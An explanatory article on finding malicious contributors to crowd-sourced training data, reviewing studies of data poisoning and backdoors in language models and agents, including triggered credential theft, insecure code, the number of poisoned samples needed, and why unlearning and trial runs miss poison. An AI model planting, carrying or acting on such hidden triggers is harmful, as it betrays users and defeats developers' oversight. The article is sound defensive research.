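# Detecting malicious contributors to crowd-sourced training data before a model is trained

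## Crowd-sourced training data and the people who corrupt it

Crowd-sourced training data is data used to train a machine-learning model and supplied by large numbers of people, most of whom the developer does not know. They may be paid workers, chatbot users or volunteers who edit a public website. Each person or account that supplies data is a contributor. Most contributors mean well, but a few deliberately submit wrong or harmful data, and a model trained on that data can learn their errors or behaviour they planted.

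Researchers in two fields, statistics and computer security, have worked on finding these malicious contributors. Statisticians have studied unreliable raters since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rate (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, *Balancing Quality and Variation*, 2025). In computer security, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms.

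### What the crowd supplies

The simplest contribution is a label, a category that a worker picks for an item. For *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label Reddit posts and comments as for Brexit, against it or neither. Eight workers labelled each text, and the researchers kept the majority's choice.

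Written demonstrations take more skill, because the contributor writes the answer a model should learn to give. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its output. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for that model.

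In a preference judgement, the contributor reads two or more replies from a model and picks the better one. Training then moves the model towards the kind of reply contributors chose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hires workers for this through data work platforms. The same workers also evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from the model.

Users of a finished chatbot contribute as well, usually without pay. Anthropic may train on a conversation if the user sends feedback with a thumbs button or otherwise allows it, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). OpenAI may use conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. What users type varies in quality. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined part of the public's conversations with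 Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowd workers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about one in eight messages overall, to be rude or inappropriate.

Public edits are the loosest kind of contribution, since the editor may not know that a developer will use the text. Developers copy Wikipedia and much of the open web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but a copy made before then keeps the vandalised text permanently.

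These contributors control different parts of a training example. A paid labeller chooses the label but not the item, a Wikipedia editor chooses the words but leaves any labelling to somebody else, and someone who writes both a prompt and its answer controls the whole example. This affects which checks a defender can use. If eight people have labelled the same comment, the collector can compare their answers, but an essay that one person wrote has no second version for comparison.

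### From collection to the first training run

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) divides the work among a data contributor, a data curator who collects and prepares the data, and a model trainer. One company can be both curator and trainer, as large AI developers often are, although they also buy data from outside firms.

The collector first posts paid tasks, adds a feedback button or sends out a web crawler, and decides which accounts or sites to accept. Contributors then submit their work. In paid projects, the collector may mix in gold questions, tasks whose correct answers it already knows. When several people do the same task, the collector combines their answers into one, often by majority vote.

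OpenAI says it then cleans the data before training by removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety. Anthropic lists similar steps. Neither company's public summary describes checks on individual contributors, but this is only weak evidence that the companies don't run them, because the European Union's form for these summaries has no question about such checks.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text, which for GPT-6 Astra was more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages and public edits are mostly used at this stage. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using much smaller and more carefully made sets of examples, including demonstrations and preference judgements. For detection, the first training run is the first time any model learns from a given batch of contributions. Chatbot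 users can give feedback only once the chatbot is in service, so for their feedback, the first training run is the first one that includes it.

### Honest, careless and malicious contributors

An honest contributor does the task as asked and may still give an answer that others reject. A worker on the Brexit project could read the whole discussion and sincerely choose a label that most of the other seven did not. Rizoiu and colleagues discarded texts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, because they took such disagreement as a sign that the text was ambiguous.

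Careless contributors make avoidable mistakes or skip the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for handing their tasks to an AI. One of them said they "just needed a little boost", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which quotes Cox's report. The resulting data may be bad, but nothing suggests that this contractor wanted to damage a model.

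Spammers are more careless still, submitting as much as they can for the pay by guessing at random or giving one fixed answer. A few prolific workers on the Brexit project did this without reading the texts. Some spammers are automated programs, according to *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024). Rizoiu and colleagues call their spammers malicious, but that word is better reserved for people who want the answer to be wrong, since spammers don't care either way. Researchers disagree about this boundary. Fleisig and colleagues found that some definitions require intent, while others cover any lack of attention.

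A part-time malicious contributor, whom Ju and colleagues call a "part-time troll", sabotages some of the work and does the rest properly or at random. Any single bad choice from such a person looks like an ordinary mistake. At least one such contributor is on record in paid preference work. A contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they either ignored the replies and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that it made much difference.

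Colluding contributors agree on their wrong answers to steer the majority vote. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated them as workers who all give the same randomly chosen label to a task. If five people label each item, three who collude can decide every result. One person can do the same with three accounts that pose as independent contributors, known as Sybil accounts. Collusion also undermines more sophisticated ways of combining answers. Many of these assume that contributors make mistakes independently, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, so they count three matching answers from a colluding group as three separate pieces of evidence.

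The best-known case of users who set out together to corrupt a system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it. In less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists, and Microsoft took it offline the day after its release. The company blamed a "coordinated attack" and admitted that it had overlooked this form of abuse. Tay learned only some of this behaviour from users, although it is often remembered as a machine that the public taught to be racist. CNN (2016) reported at the time that users had found Tay would post anything they typed after the words "repeat after me", which involved no learning. Others tricked the bot into agreeing with hateful statements. For a data collector, the more useful detail is that Microsoft did not seem to filter what Tay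 took in from users after its release as it said it had filtered the public data behind Tay.

### What poisoned data does to a model

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or changing samples. Attacks differ in what the adversary wants the trained model to do.

Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is of little use. Email spam filters were an early target. In 2008 researchers showed that spam padded with words from ordinary mail could teach a filter to block legitimate messages. In the simplest version, contributors submit wrong labels. This attack may need a large share of the training data to succeed, and routine accuracy tests usually reveal the damage.

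In targeted poisoning, the adversary tries to cause errors on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. For instance, a group of contributors might label every review of one company's product as positive. Researchers call the attack subpopulation poisoning when it targets a whole class of inputs, such as everything written in one dialect.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The first published example, from 2017, was in image recognition. Researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and gave those pictures a false label, and the trained model then applied that label to any picture with the patch. Triggers in text can be as short as a single character or as long as a sentence. To use a backdoor, an adversary needs access to both the training data and the model's later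 inputs.

Huang and colleagues note that targeted attacks and backdoors are harder to notice than broader attacks because they leave accuracy unchanged on all inputs they don't target. A developer who looks only at the average test score would see nothing wrong.

### Measuring a detector

Any method for finding malicious contributors misses some of them and flags some honest ones. In this invented example, a collector has 1,000 contributors, of whom 40 are malicious. The rest count as honest, even if they are careless. A detector produces the following result.

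| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Honest | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious contributors that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged contributors who are malicious, here 30 of 78, or 38%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest contributors that the detector wrongly flags, here 48 of 960, or 5%. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, most flagged contributors are honest, because honest contributors far outnumber malicious ones. The same three measures apply to samples, with poisoned samples in place of malicious contributors and clean samples in place of honest ones.

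Published figures also depend on who counts as malicious. If 20 of the 48 wrongly flagged people were spammers, and the collector wanted to remove spammers too, those 20 flags would count as correct and the same detector's precision would rise from 38% to 64%.

### Judging a sample or judging a contributor

Sample-level detection assesses each example separately, regardless of who submitted it. Contributor-level detection can draw on more evidence because it assesses a person or account using all of their submissions.

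Suppose a check marks 60% of a malicious contributor's samples as suspicious, but also 20% of an honest contributor's. This is a poor guide to any one sample, but combining the results by contributor makes the check more useful. If everyone submits ten samples, the collector can flag contributors with at least five suspicious ones. This rule catches about 83% of malicious contributors and wrongly flags about 3% of honest ones, provided the check's mistakes are independent of one another. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though. An honest contributor with unusual opinions or an unfamiliar dialect may trip the same check repeatedly, and combining the results can then make them more likely to be flagged.

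Contributor-level detection also has little evidence to use when an account has submitted only one or two samples. If a contributor is malicious only some of the time and the collector deletes everything they submitted, good samples are lost too. Sample-level detection avoids both problems, and it is the only option for text whose author is unknown.

Collectors can add up the evidence against a contributor only if they have stored a contributor identifier with each sample. Paid platforms can supply a worker number and a chatbot company can use the customer's account, but a page from a web crawl may have no reliable author information. Collectors also lose the link between samples and contributors themselves, for example when they keep the majority label and discard the individual votes. Fleisig and colleagues looked for datasets that still held both individual answers and the answers of known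 spammers. They considered 22 and found two that were available and met their needs. Even when the identifier is kept, it identifies only an account, so a person with ten Sybil accounts appears in the records as ten contributors, with the evidence against them divided among those accounts.

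## Why detection has to come before the first training run

A developer could train on everything the crowd has sent and then examine the finished model for bad behaviour, instead of searching for malicious contributors first. This is appealing because most contributors are honest, and a search before training throws out some of their work to prevent harm that may never occur.

There are three reasons, of unequal strength, to detect malicious contributors before the first training run. Developers struggle to remove what a model has learned. A detector that relies on a model trained on the suspect data can give the wrong answer. Developers also use one model's output to train the next, which can pass the damage on to later models.

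### Clean training weakens a backdoor but often leaves some of it

Post-training usually uses more carefully chosen data than pretraining, but it may not remove what malicious contributors put in. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that made a language model write code with security flaws when a trigger appeared. They then gave the model safety training, using reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. The backdoors stayed active, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often after this training, which may have been chance or a side effect of better coding.

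Zhan's team ran a similar test on software agents, which are models that edit and run code. They gave three models, of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, a backdoor that sent a file of credentials to an outsider. At first it worked in all 100 test cases. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on records of successfully completed tasks, which cut the backdoor's success rate to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on more coding tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. The backdoor probably survived because neither stage contained the trigger, so the training never penalised the response to it.

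In both experiments the researchers controlled the model itself, which a crowd contributor does not. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the contributor's position in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where the attacker could only add text to the pretraining data. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. After the first stage, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of the prompts that contained the trigger. After the last stage, it did so on 92.7%. Smaller models were less affected, at 51.9% and 13.1%. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

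Clean training removed much more of the poison's effect in Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues' *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Their poison had no trigger. It consisted of short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing and Airbus, and it made models more likely to prefer that company. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of this bias, but a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect, while in Hu's experiment they kept more. The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary post-training can shift a general preference, but it is unlikely to correct a response to a cue that never appears in its data. Neither team tested this explanation.

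### Removing poison after the developer has found it

If the developer learns after training which samples were poisoned, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid retraining by altering the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the poisoned samples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They supplied a complete list of the poisoned samples and allowed each method up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tried several attacks on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model, poisoning between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

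Some methods came close to matching retraining on particular attacks. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had lowered the classifier's accuracy to 70%. Continuing to train it on the clean images raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 89% for a model retrained without the poison. The same method typically failed against targeted attacks, even though overall accuracy stayed high. Another method helped with targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

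Pawelczyk's team offered two explanations and checked them on much simpler models. Poisoned samples appear to move a model further than the same number of clean samples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also appear to move it in a direction that clean samples hardly affect. If so, even a long run of further training on clean data would be an inefficient way to undo the poisoning.

These were small models and 2024 methods, and later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. The best recent result is for backdoors whose trigger the defender already knows. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared a model's internal activity with and without the trigger, then edited the model's weights to suppress the difference. This removed code-injection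 backdoors completely, with little effect on the model's other abilities. The edit had to be careful because the internal pattern behind the backdoor overlapped with the one behind the model's refusal of harmful requests, and crudely deleting the backdoor pattern damaged the refusal pattern.

A defender seldom knows the trigger, however. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also suppresses others. They studied models with up to eight planted backdoors and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Equally long training on clean data suppressed neither. A developer might therefore plant and remove its own backdoor in the hope of removing an attacker's too. But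 two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active when the team removed backdoors of other types. The researchers also planted all eight backdoors themselves, using triggers of the same form, so an attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the one the developer removes.

Retraining works only if the developer has found the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any left in the data can put the backdoor into the new model. A developer who waits therefore has to do the detection work anyway and also pay for a second training run, which for a large model is the greater expense. This is the strongest of the three reasons for early detection. It mainly concerns cost, but if no one knows the trigger and unlearning fails, a model trained without the poison is also the only clean one available.

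### Detectors that learn from the data they check

Many detectors train a model and look for samples that don't fit what it has learned. If that model was trained on the suspect data, any poisoned samples have already influenced what counts as a fit.

A collector has 10,000 product reviews that contributors have labelled as positive or negative. Of these reviews, 100 are complaints about one brand of kettle. A group of malicious contributors labelled 80 of the complaints as positive, and honest contributors correctly labelled the other 20 as negative.

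1. The collector trains a model on all 10,000 labels. For this brand, most of the complaints it sees are marked positive, so it learns to call them positive.
2. The detector then flags every sample whose label differs from the model's answer. Among the kettle complaints, it flags the 20 correct labels and none of the 80 false ones.
3. The collector deletes the flagged samples and perhaps warns the people who submitted them. The remaining labels for these complaints are now all false.
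4. A second model, trained on the "cleaned" data, makes the same error with more confidence.

A validation set collected from the same contributors can favor the poisoned model. The developer keeps this data out of training and uses it to compare models or choose settings, such as how suspicious a sample must be before the detector flags it. Suppose the collector takes another 1,000 reviews from these contributors for validation. About ten will be complaints about the kettle, and eight of those will have false labels. The poisoned model matches eight of the ten labels, while a model that correctly classifies all ten complaints as negative matches only two. If the two models do equally well on everything else, the collector will choose the poisoned one.

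The example depends on the malicious contributors having supplied most of the labels for this kind of review. If they had supplied only 20 of the 100, the model would probably have followed the honest majority and the detector would have flagged the right samples. Model-based detection can therefore catch scattered sabotage. Backdoors are harder to detect this way because honest samples rarely contain the trigger. Most samples that do contain it are therefore poisoned, even if they are a tiny part of the whole dataset.

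*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 5% of an image dataset was poisoned, the backdoor samples had a much lower loss than typical samples. Loss measures how far a model's answer is from the label it was given, so a detector that looks for high loss would miss the backdoor samples. Some detectors instead treat samples that a model learns unusually quickly as suspicious, as Kim and colleagues describe, but honest samples can also be easy to learn.

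This second reason concerns what a detector learns from, not when it runs. A collector can avoid the circularity by using a trusted reference set, which is a small amount of data that there is good reason to believe is clean, or a model trained on unrelated data. Splitting the suspect data and scoring each part with a model trained on the rest helps only if the malicious contributors don't dominate the same kind of sample in every part. Gold questions and account checks need no trained model. These independent checks are available before training, so the circularity is no reason for a developer to wait for a first model before looking for the poison.

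### A first model's errors can reach later models

Developers use trained models to label new data, choose which web pages to keep and write examples for other models. If the model from the kettle example labels another 100,000 reviews, it will repeat its error on every complaint about that brand. The new labels come from a model, so no contributor identifier connects them to the people who caused the problem, and deleting the original 80 samples won't correct them.

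Developers sometimes have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned comments. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural strings, such as those intended to make a model produce nonsense on cue, but about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary language survived. A filter that looks for odd text, or a rewriting step that smooths it away, would therefore leave the more plausible poison in place.

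A model can also pass on a trait through data that doesn't visibly contain it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the usual demonstration, a "teacher" model with some preference, such as a liking for owls, writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the lists acquires the preference. A reviewer couldn't detect the preference by reading the lists.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same base model, and that transmission almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the preference. Copying is still a risk, but its size depends on the kind of error and on how developers mix their data. When copying does happen, late detection creates more work because the developer has to trace and replace the first model's output as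 well as the original samples.

### Why a trial run on one batch can mislead

A collector who trains a small model on each new batch, and admits the batch only if the model behaves normally in tests, can still admit poisoned data. In Clarke's experiments, some poison did little on its own but became effective when a developer added clean data.

In the main experiment, the team told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. A student fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A new student fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

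The extra training was not the cause, because the student still gave no German answers when the team trained it on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had needed. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. When the training set was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was highest, at 59%, with 30% of the lists poisoned, and was zero with all of them poisoned.

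The proposed explanation is about contrast. In the poisoned batch, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the student has no means of telling which of them goes with German. It mostly attaches the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary question about something else then doesn't bring it out. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only feature that predicts it. The team expressed this in a simple statistical model:

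L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger appears, p is the number of poisoned examples, and m is the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at 3%. The team chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% shouldn't count as confirmation.

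An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to ordinary crowd labelling. The team put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small classifier on this batch and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It classified 10% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When the team added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, that share rose to 61%. A trial could still have caught this batch if the tester had thought to try the patch, because patched images of 0 to 4 were almost always classified as 7, with or without the clean data.

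A trial on one contributor's or supplier's batch alone can miss this kind of poison, because the poison needs matching clean data to work. Mixing the batch with such data before the trial would be a fairer test, although the tester would still need prompts that contain the trigger. The result also depends on the stage of training at which the model is tested. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the planted command seldom appeared straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format in which users would give it tasks, but it emerged after the first stage of post-training.

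Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and a tiny image classifier on poison they built themselves, and they didn't test pretraining. One of the language models also learned the German habit without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. A trial will probably expose many poisoned batches, so a bad result is a good reason to reject a batch, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the batch is safe.

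### What a developer can still find after training

The case for waiting is better than these failures suggest, because audits of a finished model catch some attacks, such as poison that makes a model generally worse. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also regard a consistent political bias as relatively easy to detect. Audits mainly miss backdoors. In Hu's experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean one 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning. Some methods try to recover a backdoor's trigger from the trained model, and if one succeeded, it would supply the trigger that Kim's weight edit needs.

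After discovering a failure, a developer may also be able to trace it to the people responsible. UTrace, which Rose and colleagues built, uses gradients to do this for contributors who each supply a set of samples. A sample's gradient is the direction in which training on that sample would push the model's parameters. The poisoned samples caused the observed error, so they must push the model towards it.

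During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with a compressed gradient for each sample. When someone reports a wrong answer, UTrace computes that answer's gradient at each saved copy and measures how closely each training sample's gradient aligns with it. It then averages each contributor's highest scores, 32 of them in the main image tests, and flags contributors whose average exceeds a threshold. Using only the highest scores prevents thousands of clean samples from masking a few poisoned ones.

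The researchers tested this on an image dataset divided among ten contributors, one to four of whom were malicious. They set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The table gives UTrace's recall.

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels on one group of images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
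| Targeted attack with correct labels | 50.0% | 0% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Recall was high when the malicious contributors used the simple backdoor, but low when they altered images slightly and left the labels correct. Spreading the poison among more accounts also made it harder to trace. The low recall figures understate how useful UTrace would be to an investigator willing to check the top few accounts by hand, because it also ranks contributors by suspicion. For the targeted attack with correct labels, a malicious contributor ranked first in every case, even when nobody crossed the threshold.

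Tracing can begin only after someone notices a failure and reports it, which for a backdoor may not happen until an attacker has used it. The developer also needs the saved models, gradients computed while the contributors' data was still available, and a record of who supplied each sample. The method assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. To choose the threshold, the researchers trained models on data they knew to be clean and measured the scores that ordinary mistakes produced. A developer with only crowd-sourced data has no baseline known to be clean, and if undetected poison affects the one it uses, the circular problem returns. Ten contributors are also far fewer than a large labelling project employs. Even when tracing identifies whose data to delete, the developer still has to repair the poisoned model.

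Early detection can't replace these later checks, because some poison will get past it. Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share of their pretraining data from 0.1% to 0.0005%, as a filter that caught 99.5% of the poison would. With the rare-string trigger, the model then issued the planted command on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20.0%, though each figure comes from a single training run. They conclude that the more practical defence is to check what a deployed agent is about to do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. Banerjee and Aarne treat checks on data, audits of the model and monitoring in use as complementary.

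## How accurate the detection has to be

How much poisoned data a detector can miss depends on how much the model can tolerate. Until recently, researchers usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data. Earlier pretraining experiments, for example, let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, very large datasets would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of them is more text than most attackers could insert.

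### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and trained on half or double that amount of text per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times. The poison taught a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

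To measure the attack's success, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

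The 100 poisoned documents were almost enough to implant the backdoor. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the backdoor's progress during training. In runs with more than 100 poisoned documents, the two largest models began to respond to the trigger after training on about 100 to 125 of them.

The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where most paid demonstrations enter. Souly's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula the team fitted to these runs, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned samples. The learning rate, which the developer sets to control how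 far each example moves the model, made a bigger difference than dataset size. At the highest rate tested, 20 poisoned samples were enough. A similar experiment, which taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, showed the same pattern.

Later training on clean data weakened these backdoors, but slowly. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had learned during pretraining to switch to German, the success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. The speed also depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. When the poison came only at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples removed nearly all of its effect. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers worked faster, cutting the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But a developer can only do this after working out which behaviour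 the attacker planted, so this remedy doesn't justify accepting more poison at the start.

### Why 100 is not a safe limit

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Fewer than 100 samples can be enough in fine-tuning, though other experiments needed far more.

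In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter software agent to send a user's credentials to an outsider once the system date reached 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered cases. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

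| Planted behaviour | Training stage | Too few poisoned samples | Enough poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| German after a trigger, GPT-3.5 Turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Varies with learning rate | 50 to 90 at the main setting |
| Nineteenth-century persona for one user name (Clarke and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 100 | 600 |
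| Theft of credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | About 1,000 |
| Running an attacker's command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 | 50,000 in one model, but not in two others |

These studies define success differently, so the table is only a rough guide to which behaviours are harder to plant. Some thresholds are also imprecise. Near the threshold in Pallakonda's experiment, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Hu's results at 50,000 documents ranged from under 1% to 20.8%, with one run per model.

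An attacker may also need less poison if the trigger is more conspicuous. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived this trade-off for a very simple classifier. If the classifier can't adapt its internal features to the data, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can adapt them, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Tests on small image datasets agreed with the theory. An amount of poison that is tolerable with one trigger may therefore be too much with another.

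For fine-tuning data, the evidence supports a limit well below 50, and perhaps below 20. Pretraining on web text may tolerate more, but the only evidence for a limit of 100 is that one simple attack failed at that number.

### From a tolerable number to a recall target

Once the collector has chosen a tolerable number, the recall target follows from how much poison contributors submit:

required recall = 1 − (tolerable poisoned samples ÷ submitted poisoned samples)

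If contributors submit 5,000 poisoned samples and the collector can tolerate 100, the detector can miss at most 2% of the poisoned samples, so it needs at least 98% recall. If they submit 100 or fewer, the collector needs no detector by this calculation.

Suppose 10,000 contributors each submit 100 samples, and 50 of the contributors are malicious and submit only poisoned samples. The dataset then has one million samples, of which 5,000 are poisoned. The collector uses a detector with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and deletes everything from the contributors the detector flags.

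1. The detector catches 95% of the 50 malicious contributors, or 47.5 on average.
2. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 honest contributors, which is 199 people.
3. Of the 246.5 contributors flagged on average, 47.5 are malicious, so precision is about 19%.
4. The 2.5 malicious contributors it misses leave 250 poisoned samples in the data.

If malicious contributors submit 5,000 samples, a detector with 95% recall leaves 250 in the data, which is the number of documents that was enough for Souly's gibberish backdoor. To leave only 100, the detector needs 98% recall, so it can miss only one malicious contributor in 50. To leave 20, it needs 99.6%.

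These figures are averages, and a collector runs the detector on a given dataset only once. With 98% recall, two or more of the 50 malicious contributors will escape detection about 26% of the time, even if the detector's misses are independent, leaving more than 100 poisoned samples in the dataset. Reducing that risk to 5% requires a recall of about 99.3%. If the malicious contributors collude and submit similar work, the detector may miss all of them together, and the risk is higher.

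The amount of submitted poison is the hardest number to supply, because the collector is screening for poison without knowing how much there is. A low guess makes the recall target too low. An attacker can also respond to a better filter by submitting more. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment an attacker tries to post on a public web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, after allowing for pages without comment forms, failed text extraction and ordinary quality filters. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which Graf's team considers feasible with automated posting.

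Limiting how much each contributor can submit reduces the possible number of malicious samples. If the collector in the example accepted only 40 samples per person, the same 50 malicious contributors could submit at most 2,000, and a detector with 95% recall would miss 100 of them. The attacker could get around the limit by creating more accounts, so it helps only if accounts are hard to create.

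If each malicious contributor poisoned only a fifth of their samples, the total number of poisoned samples would fall to 1,000 and the required recall to 90%. But each contributor would also leave less evidence, so the detector's actual recall would probably fall too.

### Rarity and the false-positive rate

The recall target alone doesn't limit how many honest people the detector flags. A collector could reach 100% recall by rejecting everyone. Graf's figures include a less extreme example, in which ordinary quality filters discarded most comment pages, whether poisoned or not. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments that had survived text extraction and 92.8% of the pages with natural comments.

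Precision also depends on how rare malicious contributors are. The next table uses the same detector, with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and changes only how many of the 10,000 contributors are malicious.

| Malicious contributors | Caught on average | Honest contributors flagged | Precision | Poisoned samples left | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 180 | 84% | 5,000 | 99.9% |
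| 100 (1%) | 95 | 198 | 32% | 500 | 99% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 47.5 | 199 | 19% | 250 | 98% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9.5 | 200 | 5% | 50 | 90% |

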